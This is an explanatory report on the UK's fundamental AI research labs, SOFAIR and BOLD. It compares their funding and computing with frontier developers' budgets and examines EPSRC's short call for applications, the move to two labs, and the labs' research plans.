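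Researchers also disagree about whether hallucinations are inevitable. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) sets out three explanations: OpenAI's; a 2024 proof by Xu and colleagues that no language model can match the truth on every possible input; and the training of models on ratings from people, who tend to prefer answers that agree with them. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) argues that some hallucinations will remain at any scale and that training on human ratings rewards confident answers. OpenAI replies that hallucinations are not inevitable, because a model can decline to answer. The two positions may be compatible, since a model that can never know everything might still learn to decline when it lacks the answer. It is still unclear how much each cause contributes to the errors people meet in practice, and a university could investigate that without building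 a rival to ChatGPT.

Public money already supports some of this work outside the UK. *The Commit-Abstain Circuit* (2026), a study of why models answer when they should abstain, received funding from the Australian Research Council and RMIT University. That suggests public research can contribute, but also that a British lab would compete with academics as well as companies.

Openness may be the most dependable advantage of a public lab. Companies publish important research, including OpenAI's work on hallucinations, but they choose what to disclose. Mashable reported that the system cards for Google's Gemini models, which describe how the models behave in tests, lacked data on hallucinations. Google replied that improving factual accuracy was an ongoing scientific effort. The UK lab's grant would push it to release code and data, so other researchers could check its results and build on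 them.

A public lab would also risk less by promoting tests that don't penalise models for admitting uncertainty. A company whose model admits uncertainty may fall in the accuracy rankings while its rivals' models keep guessing, whereas a university has no chatbot to sell. But UKRI was paying for new kinds of AI, so a lab that produced only better tests would not fulfil the funding call.

### The promised uses

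The government also hoped the lab's research would lay the foundations for earlier medical diagnoses, more resilient infrastructure and faster scientific discovery. The lab was not set up to deliver these itself. UKRI wanted findings to reach the market "where possible", through open code and links with industry, but it did not require a clinical trial or a transport project. Someone else would probably have to turn a better method into a medical product and show that it helped patients.

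The UK government's press release cited RADAR, which detects railway faults as they happen, and IXICO, an Imperial College London spin-out that analyses brain scans for drug trials. UKRI had backed both. These specialised tools were useful even while language models still hallucinated.

The research could matter more directly where doctors and officials use language models to read long records. A model that summarises twenty years of a patient's notes must not invent a prescription or miss an allergy recorded halfway through.

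## £40 million compared with frontier developers' budgets

Spread evenly over six years, £40 million is about £6.7 million a year. Global Government Forum gave the total as $53.4 million, or roughly $8.9 million a year. The lab would start below that average, because EPSRC's share of the first research grant was at most £6 million over 18 months.

Alphabet, Google's parent company, plans capital spending of up to $205 billion in 2026, according to Fortune's *Fears over $828 billion AI capex spending spree* (2026). At that rate, about $23 million an hour, it would spend the equivalent of the lab's whole six-year grant in a little over two hours. The comparison is loose because capital spending buys buildings, chips and other equipment that last for years, and Alphabet uses much of that equipment to run its search engine and rent computing power to other businesses. The lab's money would go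 mainly on people. The grant is better compared with what frontier developers spend on research, computing and staff.

### Research, computing and pay

OpenAI spent $34 billion in 2025, according to audited accounts reported by Zitron (2026) and also verified by the Financial Times. It spent $19.18 billion on research and development that year, up from $7.81 billion in 2024, TechSpot reported. That is about $2.2 million an hour, or the equivalent of the UK grant every day.

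Part of the gap comes from what each budget covers. OpenAI paid $10.59 billion of its research budget to Microsoft, presumably for rented computing power, whereas the UK lab would get computing time free on top of the grant. Excluding those payments, OpenAI still spent about $8.6 billion on research, nearly a thousand times the lab's average annual budget.

Anthropic disclosed its costs in autumn 2026, as it prepared to go public. *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) reports operating expenses of $17.5 billion from July to September, including about $2 billion in non-cash charges for matching employees' donations to charity. Computing and infrastructure cost $9.86 billion that quarter, according to Sacra, a firm that researches private companies. Over the first nine months of the year they cost $18.8 billion, up from $4.4 billion a year earlier.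 Some of this spending is for serving customers rather than research. For 2025, the research group Epoch AI estimated from the company's projections that its expenses were about $9.7 billion, including about $4.1 billion for training models.

OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, has testified that the company would spend $50 billion on computing in 2026, about three times as much as in 2025, according to Epoch AI. The table shows how long each company takes to spend the equivalent of £40 million.

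| Spending | Amount | Time to spend $53.4 million |
|---|---|---|
| Alphabet, all capital spending planned for 2026 | Up to $205 billion | A little over 2 hours |
| OpenAI, computing planned for 2026 | $50 billion | About 9 hours |
| Anthropic, computing and infrastructure, July to September 2026 | $9.86 billion | About 12 hours |
| OpenAI, research and development in 2025 | $19.18 billion | About 1 day |
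| Anthropic, training in 2025 | About $4.1 billion | Nearly 5 days |

The gap is also growing, because the UK lab's grant is capped until 2032 while Anthropic's spending is rising. Anthropic spent $433 million on computing in all of 2023, according to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*, and by summer 2026 it was spending that much every four days. It has committed $895.4 billion to future computing and infrastructure, including $70 billion due within 12 months, according to the Associated Press's *Anthropic posts $17B quarterly revenue but losses continue in fresh IPO filing* (2026).

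Pay may be the hardest gap for a university to ignore. OpenAI's stock-based pay averaged about $1.5 million per employee across some 4,000 staff, according to TechSpot. The lab's average annual budget would cover that much stock pay for only six people, with nothing left for their salaries. The average may exaggerate what a typical employee earns. Epoch AI estimated that all of OpenAI's staff cost about $1 billion from August to December 2025, or roughly $600,000 a year each.

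In June 2025 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said that Meta had offered some of his staff signing bonuses of $100 million, almost twice the UK lab's entire grant. Meta disputed his account. No British university can match offers of that size to the most sought-after researchers, even with companies topping up academic salaries, as UKRI hoped. The lab would have to recruit people who wanted something other than the money, such as the freedom to publish or to work on an unfashionable idea.

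### The cost of training one model

Developers seldom disclose what a model costs to train, so outsiders estimate it. They usually look at the final training run, which produces the released version. Before that run, researchers do many smaller ones to try out methods and check that the final one will work.

Press reports collected by Epoch AI indicate that OpenAI spent $3 billion on computing to train models in 2024 and another $1 billion on computing for research, a cost it spread over several years. Only a small part of such spending goes on final training runs. Excluding video models, Epoch AI estimated that final runs took about 12% of the research computing at MiniMax, a Chinese company, with a plausible range of 6% to 24%. OpenAI's share was similar.

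At 12% of its $4 billion, OpenAI's spending on final training runs in that period would be a little under $500 million, about nine times the lab's whole grant. This figure is rough and covers more than one model, and OpenAI's computing budget has grown several times over since then. Smaller companies train models for much less. Epoch AI's central estimate for Hailuo 02, MiniMax's video generator, is $18 million, though the true cost could be anywhere from $5 million to $51 million. At $18 million, training it would have taken a third of the UK grant.

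The lab does not need to train a commercial model, so it can skip the final run. But final runs account for only a small share of the computing that developers use for research. Most of it goes to experiments, which the lab does need to run.

However, the university lab has no chatbot, so it avoids one of frontier developers' largest costs, which is running models for users. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI spent about $4 billion on this in the last five months of 2025.

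### Two million GPU hours

The lab's 2 million GPU hours a year, enough to keep about 228 chips busy, amount to about 4% of what Isambard-AI can provide.

The frontier developers have vastly more computing power. Epoch AI measures it in H100-equivalents, each equal to the power of one H100, a widely used Nvidia chip from the same generation as those in Isambard-AI. It estimates that OpenAI had about 1.7 million H100-equivalents in late 2025. With that many, OpenAI could do a year of the UK lab's computing in about 70 minutes. Google DeepMind had between 1 million and 2.5 million, according to Epoch AI, and would need between 48 minutes and two hours. The range is wide because outsiders do not know how Google divides its chips between DeepMind, cloud customers and its other AI products.

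New chips are arriving faster than these figures indicate. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, Broadcom, which supplies Google's own AI chips, shipped about 800,000 of them from July to September 2026, with the combined computing power of 2 million H100s. At that rate, Broadcom ships computing power equivalent to the lab's 228 chips every 15 minutes.

The total computing power of AI chips sold worldwide each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. If that continued for five years, the quarterly total would be nearly a hundred times larger, while the lab would still have 2 million hours a year. However, the lab would get more computing from each hour if the government installed faster chips.

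Spending the grant on hardware would not have closed the gap. Epoch AI estimates that a typical one-gigawatt AI data centre costs $38 billion to build, so £40 million ($53.4 million) would pay for about 1.4 megawatts, compared with the 1,900 megawatts OpenAI had in 2025.

The lab would receive a large amount of computing time by university standards, about 12 million GPU hours over six years. At about £1.70 an hour, that would be worth £20 million, the lowest figure that the UK government's "tens of millions" can reasonably mean. The computing time therefore adds at least 50% to the value of the grant, though it is less dependable than cash because the government can postpone the lab's work.

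### Who thought the sum too small

Few people complained publicly in March 2026 that £40 million was too little, and the published criticism was mild. An unsigned Tech Jacks Solutions article called £6.7 million a year "a meaningful commitment for a single lab", but "modest" beside what the largest American cloud companies and the Chinese state were spending. In Mean CEO's *UK pledges £40m for frontier AI research lab*, a start-up founder likewise called the investment "relatively modest in the global AI race", but saw it as a targeted effort to back blue-sky research. Neither article is good evidence of what AI researchers thought. The academic complaints that reached the press were about the application deadline.

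Capacity attributed Britain's lag to scarce capital, scarce computing power and fragmented routes for companies to grow, rather than a lack of talent. It did not criticise the £40 million directly.

All three compare the lab with organisations whose work it was not supposed to duplicate. A budget much smaller than Google's can still be enough for different work. In UKRI's June announcement, Jakob Foerster of BOLD, the Oxford-led lab, accepted that Britain could not win by outspending its rivals. His remark leaves open whether good ideas can make up for a shortage of money.

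### The case for cheap ideas

Several of the methods behind current AI came from universities. In 1997 Sepp Hochreiter, in Munich, and Jürgen Schmidhuber, at a small Swiss institute, published the long short-term memory network (LSTM), which became a leading design for language models. In 2012 three researchers at the University of Toronto trained AlexNet, the image-recognition model that set off the current boom, on two gaming graphics cards in about six days. Yoshua Bengio's group in Montreal introduced attention for machine translation in 2014. That year Diederik Kingma in Amsterdam and Jimmy Ba in Toronto also published Adam, a method for adjusting a model's settings during training. FlashAttention, a way of running attention faster on the same chips, came largely from Stanford in 2022.

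Google researchers developed the transformer, the architecture behind nearly all of today's language models, but doing so did not require Google's wealth. In 2017 they trained the larger version on eight GPUs for three and a half days, or 672 GPU hours. The UK lab's allowance would provide that many GPU hours in about three hours, on much faster chips.

These successes were picked with hindsight, but a more systematic count supports the same conclusion. Barnett (2025), in *Compute requirements for algorithmic innovation in frontier AI models*, estimated how much computing researchers had needed to develop each of 36 innovations used in Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. About half would have been possible with no more than eight H100 chips, and the UK lab will have the equivalent of 228. But among the innovations that took substantial computing, the amount needed doubled every year, so the share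 that a university could develop may be shrinking.

People who argue that ideas matter more than money often cite DeepSeek. In January 2025 the Chinese company released R1, a reasoning model that matched OpenAI's o1 and that Epoch AI presumes cost a fraction as much to develop. DeepSeek's engineers had found a form of attention that uses less memory, improved a design that uses only part of the model for each token, and trained the model to predict several tokens at once. Epoch AI sees this as part of a wider pattern in which better techniques and data cut the cost of developing a model of a given ability by about two-thirds each year.

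But DeepSeek is a poor precedent for a university lab. According to its technical report on V3, the model behind R1, training took about 2.8 million GPU hours on a cluster of 2,048 chips, excluding earlier research and experiments. Although DeepSeek was frugal by OpenAI's standards, it used nine times as many chips at once as the UK lab will have on average.

### Gains that appear only at scale

The main evidence against relying on new ideas in place of a large computing budget comes from studies of why AI has become more efficient. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) analysed hundreds of models and estimated that better methods cut the computing needed for a given level of performance by a factor of about 22,000 between 2012 and 2023. But it also found that most of the recent improvement in predicting text had come from using more computing.

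*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) tried to account for the factor of 22,000. The team, mostly at MIT, began with a small modern transformer, swapped its components for older ones and measured how much more computing it needed to reach the same score. Most modern components saved less than half the computing. All the changes together, including the move from LSTMs to transformers, made training 7.9 times as efficient. Multiplying the separate gains would have given 21.7, which shows that improvements overlap. Adding other researchers' estimates for better data and other methods raised the total to about 76, still far below 22,000.

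The researchers suspected that the missing gains depended on scale. Suppose an old method needs an amount of computing C to reach some score, and a new method needs only C/f. If f is always 2, the new method halves the computing needed, whether the user is a student or Google. But f may grow with C. If, hypothetically, f were proportional to C^0.3, it would be about eight times as large for a developer with a thousand times more computing.

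To test this, the team trained LSTMs and transformers of different sizes. Both improved with more computing, but the transformers improved faster. An LSTM needed 7.9 times as much computing as a transformer to reach a fairly easy target and 29 times as much to reach a harder one. The team projected that the advantage would grow to about 350 times at the amount of computing typical of notable models in 2023, based on the training recipe from the transformer's early years.

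A smaller gain came from better balancing a model's size against the amount of text it trains on. OpenAI researchers published a rule for this balance in 2020, and DeepMind researchers corrected it in 2022 with the Chinchilla rule. By 2023 the correction made training 3.7 times as efficient. Together with the transformer, it accounts for about ten of the nearly twelve doublings in efficiency that Gundlach and colleagues could explain. For a small training run, efficiency might have improved only twentyfold over the decade, less than the gain from better hardware.

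They concluded that new algorithms have benefited large developers far more than small ones. They also warned that a method with great promise at scale may look unimpressive in a small test, or even inferior to the method it is meant to replace.

That warning applies to the UK's plans. The University of Oxford describes BOLD's approach as testing many early-stage ideas quickly and scaling up the most promising. This is a sensible way to use a limited budget, but if the early tests are too small, the lab could discard some of its best ideas without knowing it. Small experiments have misled well-funded researchers too. Later work traced the error in OpenAI's rule, which the Chinchilla rule corrected, partly to the small size of the models OpenAI tested.

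The MIT study also suggests that a lab could get round the problem by training each new design at several sizes and looking for a widening advantage, instead of ranking designs by their scores at one size. Its largest transformer had 29 million parameters, the adjustable numbers that a model learns in training, whereas DeepSeek-V3 has 671 billion. Yet even among the study's tiny models, the transformer's lead over the LSTM grew as the amount of computing increased. The transformers with and without the other post-2017 components improved at nearly the same rate, so the method can also identify changes that help about equally at any scale.

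The MIT team's job was easier because they already knew the transformer had succeeded. Their figure for 2023 depends on a long projection from very small models, so a modest error in the rate of improvement would change it a lot. They did not run their own experiments on training data and left out the newer methods that teach models to reason. The study is better evidence that some gains grow with scale than it is for any particular factor.

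The study also measures progress only by how much computing a model needs to reach a given score at predicting text. UKRI's lab could succeed in other ways. A method that makes a model indicate when it lacks an answer might save no computing. FlashAttention, which saves time and energy without reducing the number of calculations, would not register on the study's main measure.

Research is also becoming more expensive because AI now does some of the work. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI researchers' use of coding agents, valued at the prices outside customers pay, was recently doubling about every month. These agents write and run experiments, so a researcher with a large allowance can try more ideas in a week. British academics can use similar tools, but they would have to pay for them from the grant.

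### What the lab could train

Three assumptions give a rough estimate of how large a model 2 million GPU hours could train. Engineers commonly estimate the calculations in a training run as six times the number of parameters times the number of tokens of text. The Chinchilla rule is to train on about 20 tokens per parameter. In practice an H100 chip might perform 400 trillion calculations a second, about 40% of its top speed.

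| Parameters | Tokens of text | GPU hours per run | Runs in a year's allowance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 20 billion | About 83 | About 24,000 |
| 7 billion | 140 billion | About 4,100 | About 490 |
| 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | About 410,000 | Nearly 5 |

The lab would have to mix these alternatives. Commercial developers often train on far more text than the Chinchilla rule suggests, because a smaller model with more training is cheaper to run for customers. A lab comparing new designs can use shorter training runs.

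On these assumptions, a run at the scale where Gundlach and colleagues projected the transformer's 350-fold advantage would take about 9,000 GPU hours. The lab could afford around 220 such runs a year, enough to test for many of the scale effects that appeared up to 2023. It could not easily detect effects that first appear at the scale of the largest models of 2026.

The lab cannot train a frontier model. A training run as long as DeepSeek-V3's would use nearly all of the 3 million GPU hours promised for the lab's first 18 months, leaving almost none for the experiments needed to prepare it. The resulting model would match one from December 2024. Making it good enough for people to choose over OpenAI's or Anthropic's current products would take more training, more staff and far more money. The £60 million that two labs later shared does not change this, as OpenAI's research budget for 2025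 came to about that much every day and a half.

The budget is enough for most of the work UKRI asked for. Theory needs little computing power. A team could also develop a new architecture or learning rule, compare it with a transformer at sizes up to several billion parameters, and publish the code and the failed attempts.

If an idea passes those tests, the lab would find it harder to arrange a trial at hundreds of billions of parameters. Britain has a machine for this, since Isambard-AI could complete a training run the size of DeepSeek-V3's in about three weeks using all of its chips. UKRI's terms also list "large-scale research for public benefit" as one reason to give work priority on the AIRR. But the guaranteed 2 million hours a year would not cover such a run. Without a special allocation, the lab would need a partner with thousands of chips to spare, and many of the organisations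 that have them are frontier developers or their suppliers.

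## Objections to the one-month call for applications

A university research manager made the most specific public criticism of the lab, which was about the time applicants had to bid. EPSRC opened the call on 2 March 2026, according to UKRI's *Fundamental AI Research Lab Intent to Apply* (2026), but most researchers would have heard of it only when the UK government announced the lab two days later. Organisations had to register by 16 March and submit full bids by 31 March. EPSRC planned to interview applicants on 16 and 17 April and start the grants on 1 May.

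Bidders had 29 days, 22 of them working days. They also had to register by an earlier deadline, and EPSRC would not accept a bid from an organisation that had failed to do so. Researchers had even less time, because each university could lead only one bid and they had to agree on a team before anyone wrote much. At Cambridge, where ai@cam coordinated the bid, interested researchers had until 5pm on 11 March to come forward, according to the University of Cambridge's *EPSRC Fundamental AI Research Lab call*.

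The table also shows when bids would have closed under UKRI's usual minimum of eight weeks.

| Date in 2026 | Step | Days after opening |
|---|---|---|
| 2 March | EPSRC opens the call | 0 |
| 4 March | Ministers announce the lab | 2 |
| 11 March | Cambridge's internal deadline | 9 |
| 16 March | Registration closes | 14 |
| 31 March | Bids close | 29 |
| 16 and 17 April | Interviews | 45 and 46 |
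| 27 April | Bids would have closed after eight weeks | 56 |
| 1 May | Planned start of the grants | 60 |

An eight-week call that opened on 2 March would have closed ten days after the interviews. EPSRC would have had to open the call at the beginning of February to allow eight weeks and keep the May start.

Applicants had one month to write a four-page case for their research and up to 7,550 words of other text on matters such as staffing, costs, ethics and doctoral training. A vice-chancellor or equivalent had to approve a statement of the university's support. The average grant UKRI awarded by competition in 2022-23 was £0.5 million, according to the National Audit Office's *UK Research and Innovation* (2025). The lab's first research grant alone could be 12 times as large.

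EPSRC also corrected the rules while people were writing their applications. At first only universities could apply, but on 5 March it opened the call to research organisations. This left an independent institute that had ruled itself out with 11 days to register. On 13 March, the last working day before registration closed, UKRI added a note that applicants were not bound to the partners they named on the form.

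### Grainger's criticism and UKRI's reply

Kirsty Grainger said in Times Higher Education's *UKRI’s three-day research grant call ‘unfair on applicants’* (2026), published on 8 June, that the AI lab's call was open for less than the eight weeks UKRI expects. Grainger was once UKRI's head of strategy and now directs research and impact services at the University of Bath. She cited the lab as another example while mainly criticising a £10 million offshore wind call from Innovate UK, the part of UKRI that funds business innovation. That call opened on a Friday and closed the following Wednesday.

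Grainger argued that such deadlines strain university research offices, which help prepare bids and check them before submission. She also thought the deadlines lower the quality of the research, because "the highest-quality ideas and teams" may not be able to apply in time.

The one-month call could have favoured established groups, even though the competition was meant to find ideas that others had neglected. Two researchers at different universities, each with half of a good idea, would need time to discover that the halves fit, decide which university should lead and persuade both to agree. They would also have to turn down other offers, because UKRI let each researcher join only one bid. A professor with a large group and experienced bid writers could start on the first day.

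Grainger runs the kind of office that has to meet these deadlines, so she has an interest in longer ones. But she also knows how UKRI works from the inside, and she said her former colleagues there were responding rationally to the rules on public money.

EPSRC could argue that it technically complied with its own policy. *EDI in our business as usual work* promises at least eight weeks "unless an urgent business requirement dictates otherwise" or the reasons are beyond EPSRC's control. A start date agreed with a ministry might qualify under either exception, which makes the promise rather weak. In February, EPSRC staff noted on the scheme's equality form that they would have to consider sign-off for a policy exemption for a short call, but they did not record there whether they got it.

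A UKRI spokesperson told Times Higher Education that an eight-week application window was the funder's "standard position", but that external or strategic factors sometimes made a shorter one necessary. UKRI then expected its staff to reduce the disadvantage to applicants, for example by announcing the call early or asking for less in the application. EPSRC did ask all applicants to the AI lab call for less, but it gave only some of them early notice.

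### The harms EPSRC expected

EPSRC knew before the call opened that the timetable would put some people at a disadvantage. In the equality assessment that UKRI published, EPSRC staff wrote that parents, carers and people who were pregnant or on parental leave might be less available during the six weeks of applications and interviews, and that religious festivals fell in the same period. They did not name the festivals, but Eid al-Fitr fell around 20 March, and Passover and Easter came between the deadline and the interviews.

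EPSRC's remedies included publishing the dates as early as possible, holding the interviews partly online and making adjustments for individuals. These would help applicants attend an interview but would do less for a parent who needed more evenings to write the bid.

The form offered four possible decisions, including changing the scheme and stopping it. EPSRC chose to "proceed with caution", on the grounds that it could not fully mitigate the harms within "the required strategic timescales". It did not explain on the form why the lab had to start on 1 May.

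EPSRC gave early notice of the call to its "strategic framework universities", a group with which it has standing ties. It told them in the week before the call opened, once DSIT had confirmed the money, which gave them up to seven extra days, about a quarter more time than other applicants had. EPSRC listed this among its measures to help applicants, but it helped only those in the group and so did not make the short deadline fairer. The effect on the result may have been small, because EPSRC required a record of world-leading AI research and many of the likely winners were probably in the group.

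EPSRC's policy is to publish equality assessments alongside its calls. A senior official signed the assessment for this call on 24 February, but EPSRC did not publish it with the call until 16 March, the day registration closed. Most applicants therefore had to decide whether to register before they could read it.

EPSRC compensated for the short deadline mainly with the stage gate, which let it ask for a simpler proposal in March. Applicants could not have formal partners at that point, so they did not have to negotiate with companies while they wrote.

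Moving some of the paperwork to the lab's first six months reduced the work of applying, but the lab's leaders would then have to do it while they were busy hiring. It also could not reopen the competition, because only the winner would go through the stage gate. EPSRC could use the gate to avoid spending £32 million on a weak lab, but a stronger team that had missed the March deadline could not bid for the money at that point. At best, its members could join the winning lab, since EPSRC expected it to take on new people and institutions.

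### How annual budgets contributed to the rush

Grainger blamed the way the government sets budgets. Research councils hesitate to plan new programmes for the first year of a spending review in case they get less money than they expect. Once they know their budgets, they have to fit that year's calls into a few months, and unspent money doesn't roll over.

The dates largely support her. The June 2025 spending review set budgets for the four years from April 2026. On 30 October, DSIT published its plans for dividing its share, according to UKRI's *Budget allocations for UK Research and Innovation*. The Campaign for Science and Engineering, which lobbies for research, explains in *Analysis of DSIT R&D budget allocations* (2025) that a breakdown for the individual research councils was due in December. But when UKRI published its plans for 2026-27 on 17 December, it divided the money by purpose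 and did not confirm an overall settlement for each council, according to Times Higher Education's *UKRI funding shake-up hands big rise to priority research areas* (2025). DSIT then confirmed the lab's funding shortly before the call. The call came nearly nine months after the spending review and gave applicants 29 days to apply.

Grainger described the rule on unspent money as "literally spend it or lose it". HM Treasury's *Consolidated budgeting guidance* for 2025-26 is slightly less strict. A department can carry an underspend into the next year if it forecasts the amount, usually by early December, and stays within a limit. For a department with more than £14 billion a year, the limit is 0.75% of its day-to-day budget and 1.5% of its capital budget.

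DSIT's budget averaged about £14.6 billion a year over the four years. One per cent of that is about £146 million, more than three times the lab's grant. But other delayed programmes would compete for the same allowance, and DSIT could decide whether to pass any of it on to UKRI. Grainger's version is close to the truth for an official at a research council.

The National Audit Office's *DSIT's investment in research infrastructure* (2026) describes how UKRI stopped infrastructure projects from bringing spending forward between November 2023 and July 2025, although it knew that others were running late. It underspent by £81 million, or 18%. That money was for buildings and equipment rather than research grants, but officials who had watched this happen had good reason to hurry. The National Audit Office had also found in 2025 that UKRI has limited money for new programmes in any one year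 because it commits so much in advance.

For the AI lab, though, four more weeks would have put very little money at risk. The grants were due to start one month into the financial year, which left 11 months to spend that year's share. If the lab spent its first £6 million evenly over 18 months, that would be about £330,000 a month. An eight-week call, with the same gaps between later steps, would have moved the start to 28 May and pushed about £300,000 of spending into the following year. Universities spend unevenly, especially while hiring, so the real figure could differ, but it would still be small for a programme worth up to £40 million.

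The annual budget therefore better explains why the money arrived late than why EPSRC could not wait until the end of May. Ministers may have wanted quick results in a field that changes every few months, but even then a 27-day delay seems acceptable, since it is a little over 1% of a six-year programme.

### What the short call may have cost

Rushing the call may not have saved any time. *Oxford and UCL labs receive £60m AI funding boost* (Saran, 2026) reported the result on 23 June, more than seven weeks after the planned start. Universities sometimes begin work before a funder publicises a grant, so the date does not prove that the labs started late. If they did, EPSRC could have given applicants the full eight weeks and still finished sooner than it did, provided it kept to the rest of its timetable.

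There is no direct evidence that the deadline kept out a better team. Grainger did not name one, and her point was about short calls in general. EPSRC could have roughly checked by comparing the organisations that registered with those that bid, but it had told applicants it would delete the registration data in May 2026, the month before her criticism appeared.

Who won also does little to show whether the short deadline affected the result. Oxford leads one of the two labs, and University College London leads the other with Cambridge, Oxford and Edinburgh as partners, according to the University of Edinburgh's *School of Informatics researchers part of new research lab*. Large universities like these can assemble a bid in four weeks, but they would also be favourites in a longer competition.

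Grainger's criticism of how EPSRC chose the lab is convincing, but she did not argue that the research was a poor use of money. A rushed competition can still pick a good team. If it picked the second-best team, the public loses whatever more the best team would have achieved. That could be nothing or, in blue-sky research, the one idea that would have worked. The research itself will have to be judged by what the labs produce.

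UKRI has since made it easier to prepare for calls. In its equality plan for 2026 to 2029, EPSRC committed to announcing calls in advance or listing those due in the next quarter, "where feasible". In its delivery plan for 2026 to 2027, UKRI promised quarterly lists covering all its councils. The September list, in UKRI's *Future research and innovation funding opportunities*, included several schemes whose funding was still to be confirmed. EPSRC could have announced the AI lab provisionally in the same way, before DSIT confirmed the money, and given teams several more weeks to find one another. UKRI still warns that it will not list some calls in advance.

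## The change to two labs in June 2026

On 23 June 2026 UKRI announced two winners instead of one and raised the funding from £40 million to up to £60 million. UKRI attributed the change to the "significant opportunity" it had found through the competition, which presumably means the panel did not want to turn down either of two bids. University College London (UCL) leads the Science of Fundamental AI Research Lab (SOFAIR), with Cambridge, Oxford and Edinburgh. Oxford leads the British Open-ended Learning and Discovery Lab (BOLD), with UCL and Imperial College London.

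The total funding grew by half while the number of labs doubled, so each lab can expect less than the £40 million the government first offered to one. An even split would be at most £30 million each, the figure Ntumba gives in *Imperial joins Oxford and UCL in BOLD*. According to the University of Oxford's advert for BOLD's first research fellows, that consists of about £8 million at the start and a possible £22 million later.

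| | Single lab (March) | Each lab, if split evenly (June) | Both labs |
|---|---|---|---|
| First awards | £7.9 million | About £8 million | About £16 million |
| After the stage gate, up to | £32 million | £22 million | £44 million |
| Total, up to | £40 million | £30 million | £60 million |

Each lab's first award is almost exactly what the single lab would have received. The whole reduction is in the stage-gated grant, which is nearly a third smaller. If that grant still lasts five years, each lab would get £4.4 million a year from it instead of £6.4 million.

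BOLD, at least, still has the full computing allowance that UKRI had promised to a single lab, which is 3 million GPU hours on Isambard-AI for its first 18 months.

Two smaller labs can be a better bet than one larger one when most blue-sky research fails. Suppose a £40 million lab has a 10% chance of a major breakthrough. Two independent £30 million labs would have a better chance between them unless having a quarter less money cut each lab's chance by about half, to 5%. However, the two labs cost £20 million more in total, and they aren't fully independent, since they share two universities and are both betting against the standard way of building AI.

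### SOFAIR's new architectures

David Barber, who runs UCL's Centre for AI, directs SOFAIR. He says today's systems share basic faults, such as inaccurate answers, because their architectures are similar. The University of Oxford's *Oxford researchers join landmark UK Initiative to build next-generation open-source AI* gives the fullest description of his plan and lists the faults to address as weak reasoning, poor awareness of uncertainty and a lack of explainability. Instead of adapting an existing model, SOFAIR intends to redesign the architecture, the training and the way a model spreads its work across machines. It also hopes to borrow from the way the brain combines different kinds of thinking.

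Yarin Gal, one of SOFAIR's Oxford members, has worked for years on getting models to estimate their own uncertainty. In *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (2024), Farquhar, Kossen, Kuhn and Gal asked a model the same question several times and grouped the answers by meaning. If p is the share of answers in each group, the uncertainty is the sum of −p ln p over the groups. Ten answers that all mean "Paris" score 0, while ten spread evenly over five cities score about 1.6, a sign that the model is probably making something up. The method works on existing models but has to run them repeatedly. An architecture that tracked its own uncertainty could give the same warning in one pass, which would suit a lab that also wants to make AI cheap to run.

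SOFAIR wants its models to run on widely available hardware, which DSIT suggested could include ordinary consumer computers. Memory is often the obstacle. A model with 70 billion parameters needs about 140 gigabytes if each parameter takes two bytes, several times what a good gaming graphics card holds. Engineers can round each parameter to half a byte, which reduces the total to 35 gigabytes but loses some accuracy, or they can train a smaller model. Activating only part of the model for each word reduces calculation but not memory, because the computer still has to store the rest. A new architecture would help most if it could do the same work with fewer parameters.

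Barber's recent research includes an attempt to cut the number of steps diffusion models need. These models, which generate most AI images, start from random noise and clean it up over many passes. Developers can produce a one-step version by training a slow model and then teaching a fast one to imitate it. *Towards Training One-Step Diffusion Models Without Distillation* (2025), by Barber, Mingtian Zhang and colleagues, showed that the fast model could learn without the slow one's guidance, although it still had to start from the slow model's parameters. The result improves efficiency in one area of AI but is some way from a new design for the whole field.

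SOFAIR is also developing an open-source "multimodal frontier foundation model" to test its ideas. "Multimodal" means that it handles several kinds of data, such as text and images. Building a model for this purpose makes sense, because researchers need one in which to try new components. But "frontier" overstates what the lab can build, because it could not train a model of that class even with as much computing time as BOLD.

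Barber also directs the Gen AI Hub, a research network that EPSRC has funded since 2024, and many of its members joined SOFAIR. He told Niven, in *David Barber to lead national research lab to make AI more accessible*, that experience at the Hub had greatly helped the bid. The overlap in membership fits the worry that a one-month call would favour people who already knew one another, though it may equally be a sign that the Hub worked as intended.

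### BOLD's search for new ways to learn

BOLD is a merger of five existing research groups with more than 80 researchers. Jakob Foerster, an associate professor of engineering science at Oxford, is the founding director. The lab has three lines of research, which the University of Oxford's *Oxford to host new UK AI Research Lab* (2026) calls "beyond backpropagation", "human-centric learning and discovery" and "embodied learning".

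Backpropagation is the procedure used to train nearly all current models. After the model makes a prediction, the computer measures the error and works backwards through the layers to calculate how much each parameter contributed to it. This backward pass accounts for about two-thirds of the calculation in training and requires the computer to keep the intermediate results from the prediction in memory. When many machines train one model, they have to exchange corrections to the parameters constantly, and a full set for a model with 7 billion parameters takes up about 14 gigabytes. Fast connections between chips are therefore essential, which is one reason companies train models in huge data centres.

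Evolution strategies avoid the backward pass. The computer makes N copies of the model, adds a different random change εᵢ, scaled by a small number σ, to the parameters θ of each copy, and gives each copy a score sᵢ for how well it does the task. It then moves the original towards the changes that scored well:

new θ = θ + (α / Nσ) × Σ sᵢεᵢ

Here α sets the size of the step. A machine testing one copy has to send back only a single number, its score, because the other machines can regenerate the same random change from a shared seed. But the method is noisy. With billions of parameters, most random changes provide very little information, so it needs a great many copies.

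*Evolution Strategies at the Hyperscale* (2025), by Sarkar, Fellows and others, including Foerster and his BOLD colleague Shimon Whiteson, greatly reduced the computation the copies required. A layer of a model is typically a large grid of numbers. For a grid of 4,096 by 4,096, a full random change consists of nearly 17 million numbers. The team instead multiplied two thin strips of random numbers, 8,192 in all, to produce a simpler change covering the whole grid. Averaging over many copies compensates for the crudeness of each change. The method was competitive with a standard technique for improving a language model's reasoning. It also trained a small language model that used only whole numbers, which backpropagation handles badly. The experiments did not show that it could replace backpropagation in training a large model from the beginning.

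This is probably the best guide to what BOLD means by less centralised computing. If contributors exchange only scores, a university in Leeds and a company in Lyon could help train the same model over an ordinary internet connection, though each would still need a machine big enough to run the model. BOLD wants outside organisations to contribute in roughly this way so that they can shape models to their own needs.

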